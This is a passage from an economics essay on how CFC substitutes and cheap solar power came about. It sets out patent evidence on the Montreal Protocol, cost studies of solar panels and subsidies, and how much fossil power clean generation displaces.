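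The extra cost was still small beside the price of the finished product. If a refrigerator holds 0.2 kilograms of refrigerant and the price rises from $1.50 to $15 per kilogram, the refrigerant costs $2.70 more. A manufacturer whose rivals still used CFCs would have avoided even that expense, but few customers would have noticed it if every manufacturer had to pay it.

### The case that substitutes came first

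Sunstein explains the Montreal Protocol by national self-interest. EPA calculated at the time that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165. If the country had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been $1,373 billion. American companies had also made progress on substitutes by 1986 and saw a chance to sell them abroad. European officials suspected that the Americans had already developed substitutes in secret.

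Given the benefits in these figures, the treaty would have been worth signing even at a hundred times the cost, so the case for it does not really depend on cheap substitutes. Low costs matter more for explaining why industry resisted so little.

In 1994, the economist Scott Barrett provided a theoretical basis for the view that treaties follow low costs. In his model, each country bears the full cost of cutting its own pollution, but all countries share the benefit. Suppose there are ten countries, and a cut by any one of them is worth 1 to each. If the cut costs 0.5, every country will make it without a treaty. If it costs 3, it is still worth 10 to the world, but the country that makes it gets only 1 back, so each country would rather leave the cutting to the others. Barrett concluded that treaties attract many members only when cuts are cheap, which is also when countries would make most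 of the cuts without a treaty.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, took the opposite view. He argued that the protocol pushed industry in directions it had considered impossible two years earlier, but his evidence for the effect on research was a handful of press articles. He also recalled that the outcome was in doubt until the last minute, and that President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, overruled opponents of the treaty in his own administration.

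DuPont's history supports both sides. The company identified HFC-134a as a replacement refrigerant in 1976, patented a process for making it in 1980, and applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives just before and after the treaty was signed. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* cites these patents as evidence that technical progress enabled political action, though it accepts that the threat of regulation helped motivate the research.

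DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when scientists' estimates of ozone loss had fallen and the new Reagan administration seemed unlikely to regulate. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". When DuPont endorsed international limits in September 1986, it was earning little from CFCs and expected better margins on the replacements. Maxwell and Briscoe point out that governments had to create the market for these replacements. DuPont also expected strict American rules if there was no treaty, and wanted any treaty to give European producers no advantage.

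DuPont's position in turn made the treaty easier to negotiate, because governments had less reason to fear a limit once the industry had conceded that it could develop substitutes within five years. But that estimate implies that substitutes were "available" in 1987 only in the sense that the molecules were known. Manufacturers could not yet buy a replacement refrigerant by the tonne and put it into new machines.

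### Dugoua's test

Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, used patents and scientific articles to find out when research on CFC substitutes took place. Research should have been under way before the 1987 treaty if substitutes were largely ready by then, but most of it should have come afterwards if the treaty prompted the work.

Dugoua listed 14 molecules that experts had considered good candidates to replace CFCs, 12 of them from an industry study of December 1988. A program searched 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million articles for every name of each molecule, and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one of the molecules. Because most of the list dates from after the treaty, it may leave out candidates that firms had worked on earlier and dropped. That would make research before 1987 look scarcer than it was.

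A rise after 1987 could also reflect a general boom in chemical research. Dugoua therefore compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. The main comparison group consisted of the 28 pollutants whose counts had followed the most similar trend before the treaty. The estimate takes this form:

Count(m,t) = α + β × D(m) × Post(t) + λ(m) + λ(t) + γ(t) × X(m,t) + ε(m,t)

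- Count(m,t) is the number of patents, or articles, that mention molecule m in year t.
- D(m) is 1 for a CFC substitute and 0 for a comparison chemical.
- Post(t) is 1 for years after 1987 and 0 for earlier years.
- λ(m) allows for some molecules always appearing more often than others, and λ(t) for years in which all of them appear more often.
- X(m,t) describes the subjects of the documents that mention the molecule, judged from their vocabulary, and γ(t) measures how much those subjects matter.
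- α is a constant, and ε(m,t) is whatever the rest of the equation leaves unexplained.

After 1987, each substitute gained about 21 extra patents a year compared with the other chemicals. The average substitute had appeared in 5.4 patents a year before the treaty, so this was an increase of nearly 400 percent. Each substitute also gained about 13 extra articles a year, an increase that Dugoua gives as 500 percent in the summary and 576 percent in the detailed results.

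Those percentages may be too high, because this method counts a patent once for each substitute it mentions, and almost 40 percent of the patents mention more than one. Dugoua's second method treats all 14 molecules as one and counts each document once. Dugoua then builds a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other chemicals chosen to match the substitutes' record up to 1985, and measures how far the substitutes rose above it.

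| Method | Extra patents a year, 1988–1992 | Extra articles a year, 1988–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Each molecule counted separately | 21 per molecule, up about 400% | 13 per molecule, up about 500% |
| All 14 molecules together, against a synthetic control | 84 in total, up about 135% | 49 in total, up about 180% |

Even by the lower figures, research on the substitutes more than doubled. Under the first method, the increase in patents becomes statistically significant in 1989 and the increase in articles in 1990, a plausible delay for new research.

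Dugoua argues that firms had not done the work earlier and kept it secret until the treaty gave them a reason to patent it. If they had, they would have rushed to file before their competitors in the months after September 1987, but the monthly counts of applications rise gradually. Secrecy would also have been difficult, because chemical companies had to test their products with customers. And 87 percent of the 566 firms that patented on the substitutes after 1987 had never done so before, although the more experienced firms still filed 57 percent of the patents.

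The patent record for HFC-134a supports the same point about DuPont's early work. Patents mentioning the chemical rose from about one a year before 1987 to about 30 a year between 1987 and 1990. Within weeks of the signing, DuPont and its competitor Allied applied for some patents that other inventors later cited heavily, so they probably had a head start, but most of their patenting came after 1989. The 1980 process patent shows that DuPont knew one way to make HFC-134a, but later patents covered much of what it took to use it, such as new compressor lubricants.

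Public alarm about the ozone hole could have driven the research instead. To check this, Dugoua looked at six substitutes with only industrial uses, such as large chillers and precision cleaning, which shoppers would never see. Patents also rose sharply for almost all of them. This makes consumer pressure an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out that the new science influenced governments.

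### How strongly research responded to the expected price

A rough calculation relates the extra patents to the price rise that firms might have expected. In 1983, Shapiro and Warhit estimated that holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500 to 1,000 percent, depending on the compound. The elasticity of patenting is the percentage change in patents divided by the percentage change in price. Dugoua uses the lower estimate of 135 percent for patents:

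135 ÷ 1,000 = 0.135, or about 0.14

135 ÷ 500 = 0.27

On these figures, a 10 percent rise in the expected price is associated with 1.4 to 2.7 percent more patents. David Popp's estimates for energy-saving inventions are similar, with an elasticity to energy prices of 0.06 in the short run and 0.35 in the long run. A study of clean car patents found a much stronger response to petrol prices, with an elasticity between 0.84 and 0.97.

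For changes this large, the elasticity depends heavily on the formula. Economists often use logarithms instead, which treat a doubling and a halving as changes of the same size. A rise of 135 percent multiplies the number of patents by 2.35, and price rises of 500 and 1,000 percent multiply the price by 6 and 11. The elasticity is then between 0.36 (ln 2.35 ÷ ln 11) and 0.48 (ln 2.35 ÷ ln 6).

The price forecast is also uncertain. It was for a freeze on production, but the treaty required a 50 percent cut, and nobody recorded what prices research managers expected in 1987. If they expected a steeper rise than the forecast, the true elasticity is lower.

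### What the patent counts leave out

A count of patents does not show whether the substitutes became cheaper, or by how much. It also includes inventions that had little to do with replacing CFCs in existing products. The most cited patents in the sample are for medicines, including an asthma spray that uses HFC-134a as its propellant.

The 14 molecules were only a small part of what replaced CFCs. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only 15 percent of the uses of ozone-depleting substances had switched to other fluorinated chemicals. The other 85 percent had switched to different technologies, been reduced by preventing leaks, or disappeared. Dugoua's counts do not include water-based cleaning or no-clean soldering, so the treaty may have led to more innovation than the counts indicate. But the new molecules deserve less credit for the early fall in CFC production, because Dugoua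 attributes its speed to recycling, more careful use and substitutes that were already cheap.

The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the 1987 treaty, because the estimates include the effects of the 1988 proof that CFCs were destroying ozone, the stricter agreements of 1990 and 1992, and national laws. On EPA's figures, the United States had good reason to limit CFCs even without a treaty, and a strict American law might have prompted much of the same research. The evidence that binding limits caused the research is therefore stronger than the evidence that the limits had to be international.

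Private companies did nearly all of the work on CFC substitutes. They held about 96 percent of the patents, and Dugoua knows of no grant or subsidy programme for the research. Chemical companies also shared the cost of testing the new substances for toxicity. They expected to recover their spending from customers who would soon have no legal alternative.

Before regulators had approved HFC-134a or anyone was producing it commercially, carmakers gave chemical companies extra assurance by jointly announcing that they would adopt it as soon as it was available. Andersen and colleagues report that this gave the companies the confidence to invest well before the treaty would have required it.

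### Why a modest treaty led to stricter ones

The 1987 target was a modest 50 percent cut, a compromise between the American proposal of a 95 percent cut and the European proposal of a freeze. Companies could make much of the cut with measures that were already cheap, and they had more than ten years to meet the target.

Countries that stayed out of the treaty nonetheless risked losing export markets. Members agreed to restrict trade with them in CFCs and in products containing CFCs, and threatened to ban imports of goods made with CFCs, such as electronics. A manufacturer therefore could not escape the limits by moving to a country that had not joined.

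Suppose again that there are ten countries, and that a cut by any one of them costs it 3 and is worth 1 to every country. A country that refuses to cut saves 3 and loses 1, so it comes out 2 ahead. If refusing also costs it 2.5 in lost trade, it does better to join. The same loss of trade would not be enough to secure a deeper cut that costs 8, because a country that refused would save 8 and lose only 3.5. But if firms learn enough from the first cut to bring the cost of the deeper one down to 3, the countries can agree on that as well.

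Dugoua uses this kind of reasoning to reconcile the patent evidence with Barrett's theory. As the theory predicts, countries agreed only to limits they expected to be able to afford. The limit then led firms to do research, which made stricter limits affordable a few years later. Barrett's original model left this out because it held the cost of cutting pollution constant.

| Year | Agreement | Main new commitments |
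|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Montreal | Halve CFCs by 1998; freeze halons, used in fire extinguishers, from 1992 |
| 1990 | London | End CFCs by 2000; limit two solvents; create a fund for developing countries |
| 1992 | Copenhagen | End CFCs by 1996; limit HCFCs and the pesticide methyl bromide |
| 2007 | Montreal | End HCFCs sooner |
| 2016 | Kigali | Cut HFCs by 80 to 85 percent |

The dates for CFCs apply to rich countries. Developing countries had an extra ten years before their first cuts, and from 1990 the Multilateral Fund, paid for by rich countries, covered their agreed extra costs. Legal Planet's *Climate Change Ozone Depletion and the New York Times* (2019) argues that rich countries could afford these payments largely because of "available or likely substitutes". In 1990 many of those substitutes were still only likely, so rich countries that agreed to pay were partly relying on research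 that might have failed.

Producers' interests also changed between agreements. Imperial Chemical Industries, the British producer that had encouraged its government to resist strict limits, came to see the replacements as a business opportunity. By 1991, DuPont was urging EPA to speed up the CFC phaseout. As with lead rights, a limit on supply raises the value of what producers can still sell. Congress took part of that gain with a tax on CFCs.

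DuPont was less enthusiastic about limits on its new products. It had planned to meet as much as 40 percent of future demand with HCFCs, and it warned Congress that even the possibility of regulating them would discourage investment. Congress limited them anyway in 1990. A drawback of tightening rules in stages is that companies have less reason to develop a substitute if they expect it to be banned too. But in this case the research continued, and patents on the substitutes kept rising through the early 1990s.

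### Substitutes that warm the climate

CFCs had replaced refrigerants that could poison or burn people, and the damage CFCs did took almost fifty years to discover. The HFCs that followed are another regrettable substitution, but this time the harm was foreseen. The atmospheric scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan had warned in 1975 that CFCs trap heat. By the early 1990s, some car industry executives were worried about the effect of HFC-134a on the climate, even as their companies adopted it.

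The treaty did not yet limit substances for their effect on the climate, so it gave manufacturers no reason to prefer refrigerants that caused less warming. A 2005 scientific assessment found that companies were using HFCs in some places where environmentally better alternatives already existed.

The change was still a large improvement. CFC-12 traps about 10,200 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide, and most of its replacements trap far less. According to research that Andersen and colleagues describe, by 2010 the treaty was preventing emissions equivalent to about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That was five or six times the first target of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The problem with HFCs was that their use was growing, by 10 to 15 percent a year in 2016, as they replaced older refrigerants and more people bought air conditioners.

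In October 2016, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to add HFCs to the treaty, although these chemicals do not deplete ozone directly. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) sets out the schedule, under which each group of countries reduces HFC use from its own baseline.

| Countries | First limit | Final limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | 2019 | 85% below baseline by 2036 |
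| Most developing countries | 2024 | 80% below baseline by 2045 |
| Remaining developing countries | 2028 | 85% below baseline by 2047 |

World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all countries have met their first targets. The secretariat expected that without the amendment, annual emissions would rise from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. It estimates that the schedule will avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment by mid-November 2026.

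Money is a bigger concern than ratification. At a meeting in Kigali that ended on 7 November 2026, governments agreed to give the Multilateral Fund $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. During the talks, allAfrica reported that the treaty's expert panel had estimated developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. The Ozone Secretariat calls the agreed sum adequate.

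Scientists also measure more HFC-23 in the atmosphere than countries' reports account for. This gas, one of the most potent that the treaty covers, is mostly a by-product of making HCFC-22. Limiting what companies sell does little to control a gas that escapes from the factory. Countries at the November meeting asked for more research into the discrepancy.

Some HFC uses still have no complete replacement, including certain fire-suppression systems in aircraft. Many asthma inhalers switched from CFCs to HFCs and now need another new propellant, and manufacturers have to show that each new propellant is safe to breathe.

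## Solar power: how public spending made a substitute cheap

To get rid of CFCs, governments limited the harmful product and left private firms to pay for research on substitutes. With solar power they mostly did the reverse. Burning coal and gas stayed legal, while governments spent decades funding research on solar panels, buying panels, and paying others to install them.

Electricity from the first commercial solar cells, in 1957, cost about $300,000 per megawatt-hour, and an American home uses roughly one megawatt-hour a month. Bistline's review of *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* puts the cost some sixty years later at about $20. That must refer to the cheapest projects in sunny places, because the world average for new plants is still about twice as high.

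### The learning curve

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, cite estimates that the cost of panels has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total capacity ever made. This is a learning curve, the regularity that unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Economists also call it Wright's law and write it as

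C(Q) = C₀ × (Q ÷ Q₀)^(−b)

C₀ is the unit cost when cumulative production is Q₀, and C(Q) is the unit cost when it is Q. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so a 20 percent fall per doubling means that b is about 0.32. After ten doublings, cumulative production has grown 1,024-fold and the cost has fallen to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, of its starting value.

The formula also gives the cost of supporting a product until it can sell without help. Suppose a panel costs 10 to make once makers have produced 1,000 of them, and ordinary buyers will pay only 5. The cost falls to 5 after about 3.1 doublings, when cumulative production is about 8,600. Someone has to cover the difference between cost and price on the 7,600 panels in between, which comes to about 10,700 in total, or 1.4 per panel.

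This calculation assumes that making more panels lowers their cost, which a learning curve cannot establish. Suppose discoveries in another industry cut the cost of panels by 10.6 percent a year, and cumulative production happens to double every two years. The cost then falls by 20 percent with every doubling and fits the formula perfectly, even if nobody learns anything from making panels. Causation can also run the other way, since cheaper panels sell better. The cause matters because, if subsidies did not lead firms to innovate, governments might have done better to wait and subsidise panels once they were cheap, as Gerarden (2022) points out in *Demanding Innovation*.

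### Who paid at each stage

Nemet, in *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, describes a relay between countries, based partly on interviews with 75 people in 18 of them.

| Period | Who paid | For what |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | An American company | The first practical solar cell, from its own laboratory |
| 1950s to 1970s | Space programmes | Cells for satellites, which needed high quality at almost any price |
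| 1970s | US taxpayers | A large research programme and government purchases of panels |
| 1980s | Japanese electronics companies and their customers | Cells for small specialised markets |
| From 1994 | Japanese taxpayers | Rebates on rooftop systems, on a declining schedule |
| From 2000 | German electricity customers | Guaranteed prices for solar power |
| 2000s onwards | Chinese investors and governments | Very large factories and, from 2013, the world's largest market |

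Germany used a feed-in tariff, a price for solar electricity that the government fixes when the owner invests in panels, regardless of the price of other electricity at the time. For most of the policy's life, customers paid for it through a surcharge on their electricity bills. The policy quadrupled the market for panels, and German engineering firms developed equipment that automated panel manufacture. Almost all the entrepreneurs who then built the big Chinese factories had trained in Australia.

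Chinese governments subsidised the manufacturers, so the fall in panel prices may overstate the fall in the cost of making them. A subsidised factory can sell a panel for less without using less labour or silicon, and Chinese taxpayers then pay for the buyer's saving.

In the United States, a federal tax credit covered 30 percent of the cost of a solar system. Gerarden reports that solar received $5.3 billion in federal subsidies in the 2013 fiscal year, a third of all federal support for electricity. Many states also required utilities to obtain a minimum share of their power from renewable sources. Such a mandate costs the treasury nothing, because customers pay for it through their bills. Law therefore helped make solar cheap, although it acted on buyers of solar and not on the harmful product.

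Nemet's history is good evidence about who contributed what. It cannot show how much more expensive panels would be if, for example, Japan had never offered its rebates, because people in the industry can't observe that either. Nemet (2021), in *U.S. Policy for Clean Energy Innovation*, recommends the same approach for other small technologies that factories can make by the million. The approach took six decades with solar, and Nemet thinks the main difficulty in using it again is finding ways to speed it up.

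### What made the panels cheaper

Instead of correlating cost with output, Kavlak and colleagues took the panel apart. In simplified form, their model is

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) ÷ (watts per panel × share of panels free of faults)

They collected figures on each ingredient for 1980, 2001 and 2012. Over those years the cost per watt fell from $29.07 to $4.08 and then to $1.08, in 2015 dollars.

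As with coal plant closures, the order of the calculation can affect how much credit each improvement gets. Suppose one improvement halves a cost of 100 and another halves it again, to 25. Whichever is counted first appears to save 50, and the other only 25. Kavlak and colleagues avoided this problem by using logarithms, which in this example divides the saving equally, at 37.5 each.

| What changed | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 | Share of cost fall, 1980–2001 | Share of cost fall, 2001–2012 |
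|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight converted to electricity | 8% | 13% | 15.2% | 24% | 12% |
| Cost of other materials for a given area | – | – | – | 22% | 14% |
| Price of silicon, per kilogram | $126 | $36 | $26 | 18% | 3% |
| Silicon used, including waste, as a thickness | 2.5 mm | 0.86 mm | 0.4 mm | 15% | 8% |
| Area of each silicon wafer, cm² | 90 | 156 | 243 | 11% | 16% |
| Typical factory's yearly output, megawatts | 1 | 13 | 1,000 | 8% | 36% |
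| Output free of faults | 75% | 86% | 95% | 7% | 7% |
| Remaining factory costs | – | – | – | −5% | 4% |

They then sorted these changes by the kind of activity behind them. Research, meaning anything that needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, accounted for 59 percent of the fall between 1980 and 2012. Economies of scale accounted for 22 percent. Learning by doing, meaning small improvements from repeating the same work, accounted for only 7 percent, so "learning curve" is a misleading name for what happened to solar panels. Most of the remainder came from cheap silicon, which the solar industry got for years from wafers that computer chip makers had rejected.

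Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to expand the market, such as feed-in tariffs and purchase obligations, produced about 60 percent of the fall in solar module costs. This estimate combines the effects of scale and learning by doing with half the effect of research. They assume that private firms did half the research, and did it because the market was growing. If private research achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the figure drops to roughly a third.

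The estimate also attributes all of the market's growth to policy, although some customers, including the Japanese electronics makers in Nemet's account, would have bought panels anyway. But it leaves out publicly funded research. Including that research raises the share that had some public support to an upper limit of nearly 90 percent. This supports the reader who objected when Tabarrok listed solar panels as an example of technology solving a problem without coordination.

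The totals for 1980 to 2012 mostly describe the early years, because $25 of the $28 fall came before 2001. For an adopter comparing solar with coal, the later fall from about $4 to $1 mattered at least as much. Larger factories contributed by far the most to that later fall, as the typical factory's output grew about 75-fold between 2001 and 2012. This growth is easier to link to subsidised demand than a better cell from a national laboratory would be, because a company builds on that scale only if it expects to sell the panels.

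### What subsidies to buyers added

Gerarden tested that connection with a model of the 15 manufacturers that made about 70 percent of conventional panels between 2010 and 2015.

1. Estimate how sales in Germany, Japan, the United States and the rest of the world responded to prices and subsidies. A price cut of 1 percent raised sales by between 1.3 and 2.5 percent, depending on the market.
2. Infer each firm's production costs from its share of sales, on the assumption that firms with lower costs sell more.
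3. Estimate how far costs fell when a firm's panels converted more sunlight, and how much firms must have been spending on such improvements, given how often they made them. The answer was about $109 million each time.
4. Simulate the industry again without the subsidies.

Removing the subsidies would have reduced installed solar capacity by 51 percent if costs had still fallen as they did. When the model also accounted for firms innovating less in a smaller market, the reduction was 78 percent, and prices fell only about a third as far.

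The 78 percent figure is much less certain than the 51 percent figure. The model includes only one kind of innovation, better conversion of sunlight, which explained between 3 and 32 percent of the fall in production costs, depending on the method. Gerarden assumed that subsidies had sped up all the other savings in the same proportion, and calls the result "somewhat speculative". Counting innovation raises the estimated benefits of the subsidies by 4 percent without that assumption and more than doubles them with it. The 4 percent is probably too low, because it is based on the assumption that factories would have grown just as much without subsidised customers.

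Much of the benefit of Germany's solar subsidies went to other countries. Gerarden estimates that 86 percent of the extra solar capacity from the innovation they induced was outside Germany. Barrett's theory of treaties would predict too little spending of this kind, because each country bears the whole cost of its effort while every country shares the benefits. Germany subsidized solar anyway, and its electricity customers' payments made panels cheaper for people in India and Brazil.

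### When support can stop

Germany's spending on solar subsidies would be harder to justify if the subsidies had to be permanent. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) sets out the conditions under which such subsidies can end.

In their model, an economy produces everything from a clean input and a dirty one, such as renewable and fossil energy. Each year scientists choose which to work on. A successful scientist improves the latest version of a machine and earns the profits on it for one year. Scientists therefore compare

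clean profit ÷ dirty profit = (η_c ÷ η_d) × (p_c ÷ p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c ÷ L_d) × (A_c ÷ A_d)

- η is the chance that research succeeds.
- p is the price of the input. A high price attracts research to the less advanced technology, whose output is scarcer.
- L is the number of workers in each sector, and so the size of the market for its machines.
- A is the quality of the existing machines. Improving a good machine by a tenth is worth more than improving a poor one by a tenth.
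- α is the share of production that machines contribute.

The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between the dirty and clean inputs. If it is 3, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of the dirty input cuts its use, relative to the clean one, by about 3 percent. When the elasticity is above 1, research goes to the technology that is already ahead. Fossil fuels start ahead, so scientists keep improving them and the gap widens. Pollution in the model then grows until the environment collapses.

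A subsidy for clean research can reverse this, and it can end once the clean technology has caught up, because scientists will then choose clean research for the profits. With an elasticity of 3, an α of one third, equal chances of success, and clean machines half as good as dirty ones, clean research earns about 40 percent as much as dirty research, so the subsidy has to multiply its profits by 2.5. If clean machines then improve by 2 percent a year while dirty ones stand still, they catch up in 35 years. If the government instead waits ten years, during which dirty machines improve by 2 percent a year, the subsidy must multiply clean profits by 3.3 at first, and catching up takes 45 years from the start of the subsidy.

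Moving scientists to the clean sector is not always enough to reduce use of the dirty input. Progress in the clean sector makes the whole economy richer, which may raise demand for the dirty input too.

| Relationship between the inputs | Elasticity, if α is one third | Dirty production after research has moved | Policy that prevents disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong substitutes | 1.5 or more | Stops growing or shrinks | Temporary subsidy, if it starts early enough |
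| Weak substitutes | Between 1 and 1.5 | Keeps growing | Permanent intervention |
| Complements | Below 1 | Grows whenever the economy does | An end to growth |

Acemoglu and colleagues think that clean and dirty energy are strong substitutes as long as people can store and transport renewable energy efficiently. A solar panel that works at noon does not replace a coal plant at night. On this reasoning, spending on batteries and power lines makes solar a little cheaper to use and could also determine whether support for solar can ever end.

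Like Jaffe and colleagues, they recommend taxing pollution as well as subsidising research, because a tax high enough to redirect research by itself would do unnecessary damage to current production. Their basic model assumes that neither line of research benefits from the other or from work in other industries. Solar benefited a good deal from the chip industry, so a technology without a related industry to draw on might need support for longer.

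### Early support for an inferior version

Governments might back the wrong clean technology, a risk the model leaves out because it includes only one. Armitage (2022), in *Technology Adoption and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, gives silicon solar cells as a possible example, since public support for them may have held back cells made of other materials with more long-term promise. Buyers who have just installed a durable product are out of the market when a better one arrives, so the makers of the better product sell less, learn more slowly and have less reason to invest.

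Armitage tested the idea on light bulbs, using American sales from 2010 to 2018. Federal standards removed most traditional bulbs from 2012, and many utilities subsidised compact fluorescent bulbs, which last about 8,000 hours. LEDs are more efficient and last at least 15,000 hours, but they became widely affordable later. In simulations, the early standards reduced LED sales, but environmental damage per hour of lighting was still lowest when the standards began in 2012, as they did, and the fluorescent subsidies ended after 2014. Many of those subsidies lasted longer. The best date for ending them ranged from 2011 to 2016, depending on how fast LED prices fell, which a government setting the date in advance would have had to guess.

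Durability is probably a smaller problem for solar than for bulbs, because the market has grown so fast that the panels on roofs in 2010 hardly limit what people can buy now. The learning curve is a bigger problem, because a rival material that started at the same cost as silicon but had gone through ten fewer doublings of cumulative production would cost about nine times as much.

There are signs that such a lead can be overcome. Lithium iron phosphate batteries quickly displaced an established type containing nickel and cobalt once they were clearly better value, according to Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, the annual cost report of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). They also expect solar cells made of perovskites, a different family of crystals, to reach the market soon. Kavlak and colleagues want governments to keep paying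 for research on alternatives to silicon, because firms that profit from a growing market tend to refine what they already make.

### What solar power costs now

Dardour and colleagues report that large solar plants opened in 2025 produce electricity at an average cost of $44 per megawatt-hour, 89 percent less than in 2010. More than 90 percent of the large renewable projects completed in 2025, and 91 percent of the solar ones, were cheaper than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant in the same market. By this measure, new solar power is cheaper than new fossil-fuel power in most places.

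The average depends heavily on China, which built nearly two thirds of the new solar capacity. These figures come from IRENA's report and PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*.

| Place | Average cost of new solar power in 2025, dollars per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| India | 35 |
| China | 36 |
| World | 44 |
| World without China | 55 |
| Europe | 59 |
| United States | 62 |
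| Germany | 65 |
| Central America and the Caribbean | 95 |

Dardour and colleagues attribute the high costs in Germany and the United States to slow permits, long waits for grid connections and higher spending on parts other than the panels. Power from a new gas plant averages about $53 in the United States, where the fuel is cheap, so the typical new solar plant there does not undercut it. In Germany, Italy and Japan, power from new gas plants costs nearly $100.

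Some of the recent fall in panel prices may not last. Prices dropped by about two thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese companies had built so many factories that they were selling at close to cost. China is now consolidating the industry, and in April 2026 it ended a tax rebate on exports of some solar products. IRENA expects the cost of building solar plants to fall by another 40 percent or so by 2035, roughly half the percentage fall since 2010, but it calls its projections indicative.

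### What an average cost leaves out

The $44 is a levelised cost, meaning the cost of building and running a plant over its life divided by the electricity it produces, with later years counting for less. It depends on the interest rate because nearly all the spending on a solar plant comes before it produces anything. At the 2025 average, each kilowatt of capacity costs $667 to build and produces about 1.4 megawatt-hours a year. Repaying this over 25 years adds $34 to the cost of each megawatt-hour at 5 percent interest and $52 at 10 percent.

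The average did not fall in 2025, although plants became 6 percent cheaper to build, because investors wanted a higher return and output per plant was slightly lower. In IRENA's model, national conditions such as inflation and default risk explain about 56 percent of the variation in financing costs, and the choice of technology explains 24 percent. A poor, sunny country can therefore pay more for solar power than a cloudier rich one, and cheaper loans would help it more than cheaper panels.

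A levelised cost also gives every megawatt-hour equal weight, however useful it is. Solar plants in the same region all produce the most power at midday, which pushes down the price they receive, and grid operators sometimes tell them to switch off. About a quarter of the large-scale solar capacity completed in 2025 came with batteries, which let owners sell power in the evening. A large four-hour battery now costs about $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage, nearly 30 percent less than a year earlier and 95 percent less than in 2010.

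With enough panels and batteries, a solar plant can supply power around the clock. IRENA estimates that solar power with 95 percent reliability cost $54 to $82 per megawatt-hour at sunny sites in 2025, compared with $70 to $85 for new coal power in China and over $100 for new gas power worldwide, according to pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026). One project in the United Arab Emirates will use 5.2 gigawatts of panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to deliver a steady 1 gigawatt for about $70 per megawatt-hour. A plant with 95 percent reliability still needs another source to cover the remaining 5 percent of the time. At the cheapest of 252 Chinese sites that IRENA examined, raising reliability from 90 to 99 percent increased the cost from $30 to $46 per megawatt-hour, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV and storage cost declines drive rapid fall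 in ‘firm LCOE’* (2026). Cloudier countries with long winters would pay much more.

Solar cost figures also leave out power lines. The best sites for solar are often far from cities, and whoever builds the line usually recovers the cost from all customers, so it may not appear in the solar plant's accounts. In *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives*, IRENA (2025) warned of growing difficulty in connecting renewable plants to the grid and financing them.

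Other omitted factors favour solar. A panel needs no fuel, so rising gas prices don't increase its owner's costs. Developers can often complete a solar plant with batteries within two years of getting permits and a grid connection, while buyers of some gas turbines wait five to seven years for delivery. A company that needs power for a data centre next year may care more about speed than about a few dollars per megawatt-hour.

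IRENA's headline comparison is with new fossil-fuel plants, but most fossil power comes from existing ones. Suppose a new coal plant would produce electricity for $75 a megawatt-hour and an old one costs $35 a megawatt-hour to run. Solar at $44 is cheaper than the new plant, but the old one keeps running. To replace the old plant on price, solar has to fall below $35 and still deliver power when customers want it. Wind farms with batteries can now beat existing fossil-fuel plants on these terms in several large economies, including China, Germany and Britain, according to Dardour and colleagues.

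## When a cheap substitute adds to total use instead of replacing the old technology

Solar panels produced 30 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, but fossil-fuel power stations produced almost as much as before. According to *Global Electricity Review 2026*, the annual report of the energy think tank Ember (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026), renewables and nuclear power together generated 887 terawatt-hours more than the year before. Demand for electricity rose by 849 terawatt-hours, so fossil generation fell by only 38 terawatt-hours, or 0.2 percent.

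### Two ways to count displacement

One way to measure displacement is to compare use of the old technology with the year before. By this measure, 887 terawatt-hours of new clean power displaced 38 terawatt-hours of fossil power, about 4 percent of the clean increase. The other way is to compare use with what it would have been without the substitute. This estimate depends on how much electricity people would have used if clean generation had not grown, since fossil plants would have had to supply any increase in demand.

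| Growth in demand if clean power had not grown, terawatt-hours | Fossil generation displaced | Share of the clean increase |
|---|---|---|
| 849 (the same as actual growth) | 887 | 100% |
| 600 | 638 | 72% |
| 300 | 338 | 38% |
| 0 | 38 | 4% |

The two counts agree only in the last row, which assumes that electricity use would not have grown without the new clean power. That is implausible, because demand grew by just over 500 terawatt-hours a year in the late 2000s, when fossil fuels met 73 percent of the increase. The first row is also extreme, because electricity would have cost more without cheap solar, and some people would have used less of it.

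How much fossil power solar alone displaced also depends on what else investors would have built. Solar generation rose by 636 terawatt-hours. If investors would otherwise have built wind farms and reactors producing 200 terawatt-hours, solar displaced at most 436 terawatt-hours of fossil power.

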